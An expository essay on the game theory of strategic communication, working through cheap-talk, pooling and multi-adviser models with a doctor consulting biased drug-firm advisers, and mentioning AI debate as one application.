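# Getting the truth from debaters with partly opposed interests

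## What does the judge want to know, and why might informed debaters hide it?

Economists use the term "strategic communication" for communication between people who want somewhat different things. Usually, one person has to make a decision but lacks a relevant fact, while others know the fact and have a stake in the decision. Juries, investors and ministers are in this position with the people who advise them, and some AI researchers propose creating the same situation on purpose by having stronger AI systems argue before a weaker judge (AI debate). Since the early 1980s, game theorists have worked out when the informed side reveals what it knows and when it makes the same claims whatever the facts.

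Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs for a patient. The doctor hasn't seen the trial data, but two advisers have, and each works for the maker of one of the drugs. Both want the patient to get well, but each also gains if the doctor picks their own firm's drug. When the data favour drug A, the adviser from firm A has no reason to hide this, but the adviser from firm B has to weigh the patient's health against a lost sale. If each adviser recommends their own firm's drug whatever the data show, the doctor learns nothing about which drug is better.

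Game theorists reduce such a situation to a few parts. The state is the fact the doctor wants to know, here which drug suits the patient better. The debaters (the advisers) know the state, wholly or in part, and make claims about it. The judge (the doctor) hears the claims and makes a decision. Payoffs record how well each person fares, given the state and the decision. The judge starts with an opinion of how likely each state is, and the debaters know that opinion. Everyone also knows everyone else's payoffs, which *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) lists among the standard assumptions in this literature. So the doctor knows which firm pays each adviser and how much a sale is worth to that adviser, but she cannot read the data herself. She also cannot commit in advance to a rule for deciding, so she makes whichever decision looks best to her after hearing the claims.

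### Separating and pooling

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a two-state example with one informed party. A firm called Rayco wants to place Sally in one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

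| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally wants the job that suits her, since she would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it. She truthfully says whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco believes her. This is a separating equilibrium, meaning that different states lead to different claims, so the judge learns the state.

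Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco finds performance hard to monitor, so that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from it, with all other payoffs unchanged. She will now claim high ability whatever her actual ability, and Rayco, knowing this, can infer nothing from the claim. This outcome is called a pooling equilibrium. If high and low ability are equally likely, Rayco does better with the undemanding job, which brings it 3 half the time, than with the demanding one, which brings it 1 half the time. Its average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. A high-ability Sally loses more, getting 0 instead of 2, because a low-ability Sally would copy anything she said.

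In a babbling equilibrium, the debater's words bear no relation to the state. The judge therefore ignores them, which leaves the debater no reason to choose them carefully. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, such an equilibrium always exists, even in the friendly version of Sally's game. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd there. They argue that people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That is a good reason to doubt that Sally and Rayco will end up babbling, but the definition of equilibrium does not exclude it.

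Partial pooling lies between these extremes: the judge learns something about the state but not everything, usually a range in which it lies. With only two states, partial pooling requires some randomness, as in an example by Lipnowski and Ravid that Wolitzky (2024) uses in *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk. In a medical version of the example, a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. A cheap drug treats condition 1 and an expensive drug treats condition 2. The doctor's payoff is 1/3 for the right drug, −1 for the wrong drug and 0 for prescribing nothing, so she prescribes a drug only if she is at least 75% sure it is the right one. The adviser earns 1 when she prescribes the cheap drug and 2 when she prescribes the expensive one, and does not care about the patient.

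In equilibrium the adviser always reports condition 2 when the patient has it. When the patient has condition 1, the adviser reports it truthfully two times in three and otherwise reports condition 2. Out of six typical patients, the adviser reports condition 1 for two, always correctly, and condition 2 for four, correctly for three of them. Three in four is exactly the doctor's threshold, so after a report of condition 2 she is indifferent and prescribes the expensive drug half the time. The adviser therefore expects a payoff of 1 from either report and has no reason to change. The doctor learns something even though the adviser has no interest in the truth. This arrangement is fragile because the adviser has to keep to the right frequencies while not caring which report to make, and Wolitzky doubts that it would survive if advisers had small private preferences.

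### What the judge makes of an unexpected claim

These examples use perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each debater makes the claim that serves them best, given how the judge will respond. After each claim, the judge makes the best decision given her beliefs. She forms those beliefs by Bayes' rule, taking into account how often debaters would make that claim in each state.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the judge should believe after a claim that nobody makes in equilibrium, so she may believe anything. Her belief still matters, because debaters choose their words partly by considering what would happen if they said something else. Farrell and Rabin show this with another version of Sally and Rayco. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for task 1, for task 2, or as a manager who picks the task. Sally gets 2 if hired for the right task, 1 if hired for the wrong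 one and 3 as manager; Rayco gets 5, −2 and 3 in the same cases. In one equilibrium, Sally reveals the right task and gets 2. If she kept quiet and Rayco still thought both tasks equally likely to be right, it would make her manager and she would get 3. The revealing equilibrium therefore survives only if Rayco treats her silence as if she had named a task, say task 1. Farrell and Rabin reasonably call that reading weird, but Bayes' rule allows it.

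With one debater and free talk, the judge can always treat an unused phrase as a synonym for a used one. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that the formal tests economists apply to off-path beliefs (beliefs after claims that should not occur) therefore exclude nothing in such games. With two debaters, the judge can hear a contradiction that synonyms cannot remove. If both advisers tell the truth in equilibrium, the doctor could hear "A" or "B" from either of them, but she should never hear "A" from one and "B" from the other. Whether honesty is stable depends on what she would conclude if she did.

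### What debaters can prove, and what they are after

All the claims so far have been cheap talk, meaning that advisers can make them freely and nobody can check them. The advisers might instead hold verifiable evidence, such as a trial report that they can hand over or keep back but cannot forge. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she is at least as good as she sounds, but not that she is no better, since a listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose.

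This difference can determine how much the judge learns. Suppose every debater wants to look as good as possible and none can lie. The best one shows proof of its quality. The next best must then do the same to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on down the ranking until the judge knows everyone's quality. If the same debaters have only cheap talk, they all claim to be the best and the judge learns nothing.

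Motives need as much care as evidence, because advisers may depart from the truth for different reasons. The adviser from firm B may want to steer the decision, so that the doctor prescribes drug B. Or she may want to be chosen, so that the doctor trusts her over her rival and keeps consulting her, whichever drug she has to recommend. She may also want the patient to get the right drug. Valsecchi's survey divides the game-theoretic work between the first two motives. In some models the listener takes a decision that matters to the expert, and in others the listener grades the expert as a predictor. These two motives can lead to opposite recommendations. An adviser who wants to sell B recommends it, but one who wants to be believed may recommend A, against both the data and her own firm, if she thinks the doctor already favours it.

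An adviser's truth weight is how much she gains from a correct decision, compared with one in her own favour. At one extreme, the adviser and judge rank the decisions alike in every state, and a fully revealing equilibrium exists. At the other, one's gain is always the other's loss, and no equilibrium leaves either of them better off than babbling would. Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and according to Wolitzky, the best-known model of cheap talk grew out of curiosity about the cases in between.

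### One biased adviser

That model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A single adviser knows the state and the judge does not. In the textbook version, the state *s* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It could be the right dose of a drug, as a fraction of the maximum. The judge picks a decision *d*, and the judge's loss is the squared error, (*d* − *s*)². The adviser's loss is (*d* − *s* − *b*)², so the adviser wants the decision to be higher than the right one by *b*, the bias.

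It helps to multiply the adviser's payoff out:

−(*d* − *s* − *b*)² = −(*d* − *s*)² + 2*b*(*d* − *s*) − *b*²

The first term on the right is the judge's own payoff. This adviser cares about accuracy just as much as the judge does, but also gains 2*b* for every unit the decision goes up. Even the modest incentive at *b* = 0.1 is enough to prevent precise communication. If the judge took reported numbers at face value, an adviser who knew the right dose to be 0.5 would report 0.6. If the judge subtracted 0.1 from every report, the adviser would add another 0.1.

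Farrell and Rabin point out that a claim can be informative without being precise, so talk can still be useful here. Suppose the judge distinguishes only "low" from "high". The adviser can then no longer exaggerate slightly, but only by jumping from one to the other, which is often further than the adviser wants to go.

Let the adviser say "low" when the state is below some cutoff *t* and "high" when it is above. After "low" the judge's best decision is the middle of the lower range, *t*/2. After "high" it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. An adviser who finds the state exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two claims; otherwise advisers just to one side of it would switch. Indifference means that the adviser's ideal decision, *t* + *b*, lies halfway between the two decisions on offer:

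*t* + 0.1 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = 0.25 + *t*/2

The solution is *t* = 0.3. The judge decides 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

The adviser never gains by lying. If the state is 0.3, the adviser would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from both the low decision and the high one, so the adviser loses 0.0625 with either claim. If the state is 0.2, the adviser would like 0.3, which is nearer the low decision of 0.15 than the high decision of 0.65, so "low" is the better claim. If the state is 0.5, the adviser would like 0.6, which is nearer 0.65, and says "high".

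The same indifference condition, applied at every cutoff, limits how many claims the adviser can use, because it makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a study that uses the model as a benchmark, gives the resulting length of the lowest of *N* ranges as (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*. For *b* = 0.1 and *N* = 2 it is 0.3, as above. For *N* = 3 it is −0.07, and since a length can't be negative, the adviser can use at most two claims. The maximum is seven claims for a bias of 0.01, four for 0.04 and three for 0.08. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only babbling is possible.

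Crawford and Sobel proved that, for a wide class of payoffs, every equilibrium divides the states into a limited number of ranges as long as the adviser's ideal decision always differs from the judge's. The adviser reveals only which range contains the true state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

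The result depends on the adviser being able to shade the truth slightly. Wolitzky considers a state that can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, the adviser still won't be fully honest, because when the state is 0, claiming 1/4 brings the decision closer to the adviser's ideal. With a bias below 1/8, even the smallest possible lie would leave the decision further from that ideal than the truth would, so the adviser can report the exact state. A doctor choosing among a few standard doses may therefore get the whole truth from an adviser who would be vague if the doctor could set any dose.

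Back on the continuous scale with *b* = 0.1, the judge's average loss is 0.083 if she learns nothing and 0.031 in the two-claim equilibrium, so coarse talk removes 63% of the loss. The claim that goes against the adviser's known leaning is more informative. After "low", the judge knows the state to within a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 after "high".

Babbling is an equilibrium here too, so the judge cannot count on even this much. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium, and a later test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, summarised by Wolitzky, gives that some support. The later test rules out any equilibrium in which an adviser who knows the state is 0 would prove it if proof were possible. Babbling fails because the judge decides 0.5, the adviser wants 0.1, and a decision of 0 would be much closer. The two-claim equilibrium passes because the decision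 is 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is. In the uniform case, only the most informative equilibrium passes. The test is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theory of equilibrium.

The adviser also loses from this. In the two-claim equilibrium the adviser's average loss is 0.041. If the judge always learned the exact state, the loss would be only 0.01, which comes from never getting the extra 0.1. The adviser would therefore gladly promise to be truthful before seeing the data, but the judge knows that the adviser would break the promise after seeing them. Both have reason to want a remedy. The obvious one is to consult a second adviser who has seen the same data and perhaps leans the other way, which raises the question of whether the judge can learn from two biased advisers what she cannot learn from one.

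## How much must a debater care about the truth before telling it?

Whether the doctor's two advisers are honest should depend on how much they care about the patient compared with making a sale. The small model below makes this comparison exact, though it is only an illustration.

### Two drugs, two advisers

Either drug A or drug B is right for the patient, and the doctor thinks the two equally likely. Both advisers know which is right, and they speak at the same time. An adviser gets *w* if the doctor prescribes the right drug and *g* if she prescribes the drug from the adviser's own firm, so an adviser whose own drug is the right one can get both. If the advisers name the same drug, the doctor prescribes it. If they disagree, she runs a quick test and follows the result, which the advisers cannot foresee. The test picks the right drug with probability *q*, which is more than one half.

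Suppose B is the right drug. Firm B's adviser has no reason to lie. Firm A's adviser can admit that B is right, in which case the doctor prescribes B and the adviser gets *w*. Or the adviser can say "A" and force a test. With probability *q* the test is right, the doctor prescribes B and the adviser still gets *w*. With probability 1 − *q* the test is wrong, the doctor prescribes A and the adviser gets *g*. The truth is at least as good as the lie when

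*w* ≥ *qw* + (1 − *q*)*g*

which simplifies to *w* ≥ *g*. The same holds for firm B's adviser when A is the right drug. Truth-telling is therefore stable if each adviser values a correct decision at least as much as a sale.

If *g* is greater than *w*, each adviser argues for their own firm's drug regardless of the data. The doctor hears "A" from one and "B" from the other in both states, so this is a pooling equilibrium. She must rely on her test and is right with probability *q*, the same as if she had consulted no one. With *w* = 1, *g* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, for example, an adviser whose drug is the wrong one gets 1 by admitting it and, on average, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 by denying it.

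The accuracy of the test doesn't affect the threshold. A lie changes the outcome only when the test is wrong, and then the adviser gets *g* instead of *w*. A more accurate test makes this rarer, but a lie that fails leaves the adviser no worse off than telling the truth, so even a small chance of success is worth taking.

A second adviser doesn't lower the threshold either. If the doctor consulted only firm A's adviser and followed the advice, that adviser would still compare *w* with *g*. If two advisers contradict each other, the doctor knows that one of them is lying, but in this model she cannot tell which. After a contradiction, which is off the equilibrium path, she believes each adviser is equally likely to be the liar, which is reasonable when their positions are so similar.

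Partial concern for the truth is enough to make an adviser tell it here, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model. An adviser who must say "A" or "B" cannot distort the truth slightly and can lie only by recommending the wrong drug.

Pooling hurts the advisers too. Each firm makes the sale half the time whether the advisers are honest or not, so on average their lies gain them no sales and only make the doctor's decisions worse. With the numbers above, an adviser's average payoff over the two states is 2.5 if both are honest and 2.3 if each always argues for their own drug. Like Crawford and Sobel's adviser, they would gain by promising honesty in advance, but they would not keep the promise.

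### A penalty for the adviser who loses

Now suppose that when the advisers disagree, the one the doctor rules against loses an amount *L*. For instance, the hospital might stop consulting that adviser's firm for a while. The penalty depends only on the doctor's decision, so nobody has to find out later who was lying.

If B is the right drug, firm A's adviser still gets *w* by admitting it. Saying "A" now brings *w* − *L* with probability *q* and *g* with probability 1 − *q*. The truth is at least as good when

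*w* ≥ *q*(*w* − *L*) + (1 − *q*)*g*

or, after rearranging,

*qL* ≥ (1 − *q*)(*g* − *w*)

The left side is the expected penalty for lying, and the right side is the expected gain. With *w* = 1, *g* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, the penalty has to be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, lying has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, the same as telling the truth.

The accuracy of the doctor's test now matters a great deal, as these figures for *w* = 1 and *g* = 3 show.

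| Probability that the test is right (*q*) | Smallest penalty that keeps advisers honest |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

A doctor with a poor test has the most to learn from her advisers but also needs the largest penalty to make them honest. When the penalty is large enough, both advisers tell the truth, the doctor is always right, and neither adviser is penalized.

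A penalty can make even an adviser who doesn't care about the patient at all (*w* = 0) tell the truth. When *g* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, a penalty *L* of at least 0.75 is enough. In general, a penalty has the same effect on honesty as raising the truth weight by *qL*/(1 − *q*), so with *q* = 0.8, each unit of penalty is equivalent to four units of truth weight.

Very large penalties can make an honest adviser give in to a lie, because the doctor's test sometimes goes against the honest side. Suppose A is the right drug but firm B's adviser insists on B. With the same numbers, firm A's adviser expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2*L* from contesting the lie, and nothing from giving in if the doctor then prescribes B. The adviser therefore does better by giving in when *L* is above 16. A judge who could commit to making no decision after a disagreement could also deter lies that way, but this doctor has to treat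 her patient.

The model also makes honesty all-or-nothing. A penalty of 0.4, just below the threshold, does not change what the advisers say. This is because the model gives every patient the same *w*. In practice, the right drug may be much better for one patient and only slightly better for another. Suppose *w* varies evenly between 0 and 4 across patients, the advisers know it in each case, and *g* stays at 3. Without a penalty, the adviser with the wrong drug admits it for the quarter of patients with *w* above 3. The doctor is right about all of those patients and 80% of the others, or 85% overall. With a penalty of 0.5, the adviser admits it whenever *w* is above 1, which covers three patients in four, and the doctor's accuracy rises to 95%.

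Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) find a similar pattern of honesty in clear cases and conflict in close ones. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* models two news sources with opposite biases. Both know the facts and report to a reader who must choose between two options. The facts lie on a continuous scale, and each source agrees with the reader when the case is clear enough. A source that misreports incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between its report and the truth. In the equilibrium they examine, both sources report truthfully except in a middle range of cases, where they randomise between true and false reports. This range is narrower than the range in which one of the sources wants the wrong decision, so sources sometimes tell the truth against their own interest. Unlike *L*, this penalty applies even if the reader believes the false report.

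### When each adviser knows only their own option

So far both advisers have known the same fact, but in many organisations each person knows mainly about their own proposal. For example, two division heads might each propose a project when the chief executive can fund only one. *Competitive cheap talk* (Li, Rantakari and Yang, 2016) models this situation with two senders who each observe the return on their own project. Each sender wants the better project to go ahead but is biased towards their own. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) describes the version in which each project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sender's payoff is the quality of the chosen project, plus a bonus if it is their own.

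Even a small bonus prevents exact reports, as a small bias did with a single adviser. Li and colleagues show that when both senders speak at once, in every equilibrium each reveals only a range that contains their project's quality. According to Banerjee and colleagues, one sender uses at most one more range than the other.

Suppose the bonus is 0.05 for both heads. In one equilibrium, the first head uses three claims and the second uses two:

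| Claim | Range of quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| First head: "poor" | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Second head: "fair" | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| First head: "decent" | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Second head: "good" | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| First head: "excellent" | 0.6 to 1 | 0.80 |

The chief executive funds the project with the higher average quality. To see why nobody exaggerates, suppose the first head's project has a quality of exactly 0.1. Saying "decent" instead of "poor" makes a difference only if the second head has said "fair". In that case, the chief executive funds the first head's project, worth 0.1 plus the bonus of 0.05, instead of the second head's, which has an average quality of 0.15. The two are equal, so the first head is indifferent at 0.1 and prefers "poor" below it and "decent" above it. The other two cutoffs work the same way.

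The chosen project has an average quality of 0.65 in this equilibrium. The average would be 0.5 if the chief executive chose blindly and 0.667 if she knew both qualities exactly, so the coarse claims give her 90% of the possible gain. The heads cannot check each other's claims, but they don't exaggerate further because each would rather lose to a clearly better project than win with a worse one.

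Li and colleagues also found that in any given equilibrium, reducing one sender's bias makes both senders more precise. In the example, suppose the second head's bonus falls to 0.02. The second head now says "good" only above 0.36 instead of 0.3, so both "fair" and "good" stand for better projects. The first head therefore loses less by giving way to them and does so more readily, which raises its cutoffs from 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.13 and 0.63. The ranges become more even for both heads, even though neither knows anything about the other's project.

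If the biases differ, then in the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the less biased sender has at least as many claims to choose from as the other and can settle which project wins. The first head has that power in the table, because saying "poor" always makes the rival project win and saying "excellent" always makes the head's own project win. But Li and colleagues show that no ranking of the equilibria suits both senders and the judge, so the judge cannot count on the senders settling on the one that is best for her. Letting one of the senders make the decision leads to essentially the same outcomes as having both speak at once.

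Committees face a related problem when members hold different evidence about the same question. Suppose two people interview a candidate separately, each gives a score, and they hire the candidate if the scores add up to at least 0. One is keen to hire and would accept an honest total of −1, while the other is wary and wants at least +1. The keen interviewer adds a point to their score. The wary one, expecting this, subtracts two points, one to offset the other's exaggeration and one for their own caution. The keen interviewer then has to add three. Each keeps responding to the other by exaggerating more, so the scores drift towards the ends of the scale.

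*Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees* (Li, Rosen and Suen, 2001) shows how voting limits exaggeration. A vote turns a member's detailed evidence into one of a few ranked categories. This discards information but stops members from exaggerating by degrees, so some of what they know still gets through. Members are also more cautious about casting the crucial vote than they would be if they were deciding alone. For example, if a single "no" blocks an appointment, it changes the outcome only when the other member has voted "yes", which is itself evidence for the candidate. Members with better information cast the crucial vote more often. The members do better by voting than by handing the decision to one of them, so coarse reports from two people with partly opposed interests can be worth more than the full knowledge of one.

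### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

Debaters often have a private interest in not admitting that they were wrong, even when they want to find out the truth. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) modelled debaters with both motives in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*. The debaters don't know the truth at the start and there is no outside judge, so the model measures how many true beliefs the debaters hold at the end. It is therefore weak evidence about whether informed advisers would lie to a decision maker, but it does show how concern for the truth affects people's willingness to argue at all.

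In the main version, two debaters each start with random opinions on three yes-or-no propositions, such as that a drug works, that it is safe and that it is worth its price. There are eight possible combinations of opinions, and one is entirely true. Each argument has two premises and a conclusion, such as "it works and it is safe, so it is worth its price". This argument rules out the combination in which the drug works and is safe but isn't worth its price. A debater who holds that combination must move to the nearest one that hasn't been ruled out. In the basic version, no argument can rule out the true combination.

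A debater's payoff is *wv* − *d*, where *v* is the number of true beliefs they hold at the end and *d* is the number of times they changed their mind about a proposition. The truth weight *w* is therefore the number of changes of mind a debater would accept for one more true belief.

The debaters choose among sixteen ways of arguing, or refuse to debate, which ends the discussion for both. Handfield and colleagues sort these options into groups. Bold arguments refute somebody's current position, often the arguer's own, by reasoning from things that person believes to something they reject. These arguments are good at finding the truth but force many changes of mind. Conservative arguments always leave at least one debater's position safe. Compromising arguments draw on both debaters' beliefs and may force a change of mind. The last group contains refusing to debate and a few arguments that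 never unsettle anybody.

They calculated the equilibria for several truth weights in debates with an 80% chance of continuing after each turn. The table leaves out equilibria in which debaters randomise.

| Truth weight | Equilibria | Best for the two debaters together |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | At least one debater refuses | Both compromise |
| 3.5 | Both refuse, or one is bold and the other compromises | One is bold and the other compromises |
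| 4.5 | Both refuse, or one is bold and the other compromises | One is bold and the other compromises |
| 9.5 | Both refuse, or both are bold | Both are bold |

Refusing to debate is an equilibrium whatever weight the debaters put on truth, because once one has left, nothing the other does makes a difference. This resembles the babbling equilibrium of cheap talk. On average, half of the debaters' beliefs are then true, the same share they started with by chance.

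At a truth weight of 2.5, no equilibrium in the table involves a debate, even though each debater would accept two changes of mind for one more true belief. A refuted debater knows that the old position was wrong but not which of the remaining ones is closest to the truth, and may have to move several times before reaching it. Both debaters would do better if both compromised, but each is tempted to let the other compromise alone. Handfield and colleagues classify this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by not cooperating but both end up worse off if neither cooperates. The advisers who each argued for their own drug faced a similar problem.

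At 3.5 and 4.5, one debater may keep testing their own beliefs with bold arguments while the other compromises, changes their mind less often and still benefits as false positions are refuted. The group's beliefs are then modestly less accurate than if both were bold. In short debates between people who care a great deal about the truth, both are bold and this loss disappears.

In some cases, accuracy falls as the truth weight rises. This happens near the border between the truth weights at which people refuse to debate and those at which one is bold and the other compromises. After discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative, Handfield and colleagues found no equilibrium there in which each debater sticks to one way of arguing. Each debater therefore has to randomise in a way that leaves the other indifferent between their options.

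A simplified case shows why greater concern for the truth can hurt accuracy. Suppose that a debater who engages with an opponent always loses two changes of mind, and gains one more true belief only if the opponent argues helpfully. If the opponent does so with probability *p*, and the debater values a true belief *w* times as much as a change of mind, the debater is indifferent between engaging and holding back when *pw* = 2. To keep the debater indifferent, the opponent has to be helpful half the time when *w* is 4, but only a quarter of the time when *w* is 8, because engaging is then more tempting. Greater concern for the truth on one side therefore goes with less help from the other.

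Where there were several equilibria, Handfield and colleagues assumed that the debaters would reach the most accurate one, so this drop in accuracy is not due to a pessimistic choice of equilibrium. The drop also appeared when the researchers instead chose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. However, the drop depends on debaters randomising in exactly the right proportions, which real people may not do, and it occurs only over a limited range of truth weights.

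When debaters in the model can mistakenly accept invalid arguments, which can rule out the truth, refusing to debate becomes the best choice over much larger ranges of truth weight and debate length. Debaters then have to care much more about the truth before arguing is worth the risk. Bold arguments also lose their advantage in long debates, because bold debaters continue until only one position is left, and the more they argue, the more likely they are to rule out the true one. More cautious debaters may reach a stalemate before that happens. When a judge sets the rules, caring more about the truth doesn't always help to find it, because experts who care only about the truth are sometimes harder to organise than experts who favour a side.

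## Can two debaters who know the same facts expose each other's lies?

Two advisers who have read the same trial data should agree on what it shows, so if they contradict each other, the doctor knows that at least one is lying. This didn't help her when she had to choose between two drugs, because she couldn't tell who was lying and either choice pleased one of the advisers. But if she can instead choose any dose up to the maximum, there may be one that is bad for the liar, whichever adviser that is, and the prospect of that dose can keep both honest.

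The model is Crawford and Sobel's, with doses again between 0 and 1 and the same squared losses, but now two advisers know the right dose exactly. Neither hears the other's report before speaking. (When they speak in turn, the results change.)

### Advisers who lean the same way

Suppose both advisers want a higher dose than the right one, the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The doctor believes whichever report is lower. If the right dose is 0.5 and the second adviser says so, the first gains nothing by saying 0.6, because the doctor still goes by 0.5. Saying 0.4 would lower the dose, and the first adviser wants to raise it. The second adviser is in the same position, so both tell the truth, however large their biases are.

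In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999, published 2002) credits this argument to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan and points out a weakness. The advisers can agree beforehand to exaggerate. If both say 0.6 when the right dose is 0.5, neither wants to back out, since a higher report changes nothing and a lower one reduces the dose. A doctor who knew about the deal would subtract 0.1, but her rule doesn't prevent the advisers from making such a deal.

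Advisers may also choose what to investigate. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) proves that when two advisers with identical preferences do so, there is always an equilibrium in which both run the same investigation and report the result honestly. In the paper's example, honest reports leave the judge either 30% or 60% sure of one of the two states. If their reports contradict each other, she is 40% sure and makes a decision that is worse for the advisers than the one honesty would have got them, whatever the result was. But the advisers choose the investigation that suits them best. In this example, they would not report honestly on one that settled the question completely, because the judge's best decisions would then be the worst ones for them.

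### Advisers who lean opposite ways

Now suppose the first adviser wants a dose *b*₁ above the right one and the second wants a dose *b*₂ below it. If the doctor simply believed the lower report, the second adviser would understate the right dose, so the doctor needs another way to respond when the reports disagree.

The first adviser reports *r*₁ and the second reports *r*₂. If *r*₂ is the truth, the first adviser lied. That adviser's ideal dose is *r*₂ + *b*₁, so he would benefit from the lie if the doctor chose any dose between *r*₂ and *r*₂ + 2*b*₁. If *r*₁ is the truth, the second adviser lied and would benefit from any dose between *r*₁ − 2*b*₂ and *r*₁. The doctor doesn't know which report is true, so she has to avoid both ranges.

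This is easy when *r*₁ is below *r*₂, which means that each adviser has gone against their own leaning. Any dose between the two reports will do. The difficult case is when the first adviser names a slightly higher dose than the second. If both reports are close to some value *r*, the two ranges merge into one that runs from *r* − 2*b*₂ to *r* + 2*b*₁, and the doctor has to go below it or above it. She has no room below if *r* is less than 2*b*₂, and no room above if *r* is more than 1 − 2*b*₁. A value of *r* with both problems exists only if 1 − 2*b*₁ is less than 2*b*₂, which means that

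*b*₁ + *b*₂ > 1/2

Suppose the biases add up to 1/2 or less. Whenever *r*₁ is above *r*₂, the doctor can choose a dose of 0 if *r*₁ is at least 2*b*₂, and a dose of 1 otherwise. Neither adviser can then gain by lying when the other is honest, so the doctor can learn the exact dose.

This agrees with Battaglini's proof that on a scale from −*W* to *W*, full revelation is impossible exactly when the sizes of two opposed biases add up to more than *W*, which is 1/2 for a scale of length 1. Battaglini also showed that if any equilibrium fully reveals the state, there is one in which both advisers report it directly, so advisers can't get around the limit by using a code.

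Krishna and Morgan (2001) reached the same conclusion in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* for a legislature that takes advice from two committee members with opposed leanings and is free to choose any policy. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) report in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* that the two members reveal everything in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium if their biases are equal and no more than 1/4 each, which again adds up to a limit of 1/2. With a single adviser whose bias is 1/4, the advice carries no information in equilibrium.

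The doctor might instead respond to a contradiction by ignoring both reports, as Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989) assumed in the first analysis of the legislative version. She then gives the dose she would choose without advice, which is 0.5. Suppose both biases are 0.1 and the right dose is 0.6. The second adviser's ideal is then 0.5, which the adviser can get by contradicting the first. The second adviser gains from a contradiction whenever the right dose is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the first gains whenever it is between 0.3 and 0.5. The doctor therefore learns the exact right dose if it is outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, but otherwise learns only that it is within that range.

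For equal biases *b* of up to 1/4, this gives the doctor an average loss of 16*b*³/3. The table compares this loss with her loss in the most informative equilibrium with one adviser, and with her loss when she has two advisers and punishes contradictions between them.

| Bias of each adviser | One adviser | Two advisers, contradictions ignored | Two advisers, contradictions punished |
|---|---|---|---|
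| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |

The last two columns describe the same advisers, with the same knowledge and biases, and differ only in the doctor's off-path belief. Yet at a bias of 0.25 she learns everything in one case and nothing in the other. Equilibrium theory allows both beliefs, so the choice between them depends on which is more plausible. In *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee*, a reply to Krishna and Morgan, Krehbiel (2001) defended the older equilibrium and found the signalling in their main result "distinctly less plausible".

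### When a small disagreement causes a large swing

A small disagreement shows why Krehbiel had good reason for doubt. Suppose both biases are again 0.1, and the first adviser reports 0.52 while the second reports 0.50. If 0.50 is right, the first adviser lied and gains from any dose between 0.50 and 0.70. If 0.52 is right, the second lied and gains from any dose between 0.32 and 0.52. To avoid rewarding a lie in either case, the doctor must choose at least 0.70 or at most 0.32. A compromise such as 0.51 would reward whichever adviser lied.

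So a disagreement of 0.02 must move the dose by almost 0.2. To justify 0.32, the doctor has to believe that the right dose is 0.32 on average, although neither adviser named a dose close to it. This belief is consistent with Bayes' rule only because the advisers never contradict each other in equilibrium. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, also worry that some equilibria depend on decisions far from anything either debater reported.

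The swing also hurts the doctor if an honest adviser makes a mistake. Suppose the right dose is 0.50 and the first adviser misreads the data as 0.52. Even the milder punishment, a dose of 0.32, gives the doctor a loss of 0.032, about what she loses on average with only one adviser.

A doctor who knows that advisers make mistakes has no reason to punish them in this way. Battaglini tested the equilibria by giving each adviser a small chance of seeing a random wrong number without realising it. Honest advisers then sometimes contradict each other, and Bayes' rule determines what the doctor should believe when they do. If both advisers are equally prone to error, and all doses and errors are equally likely, the two reports are equally likely to be right, so her best choice is close to their average.

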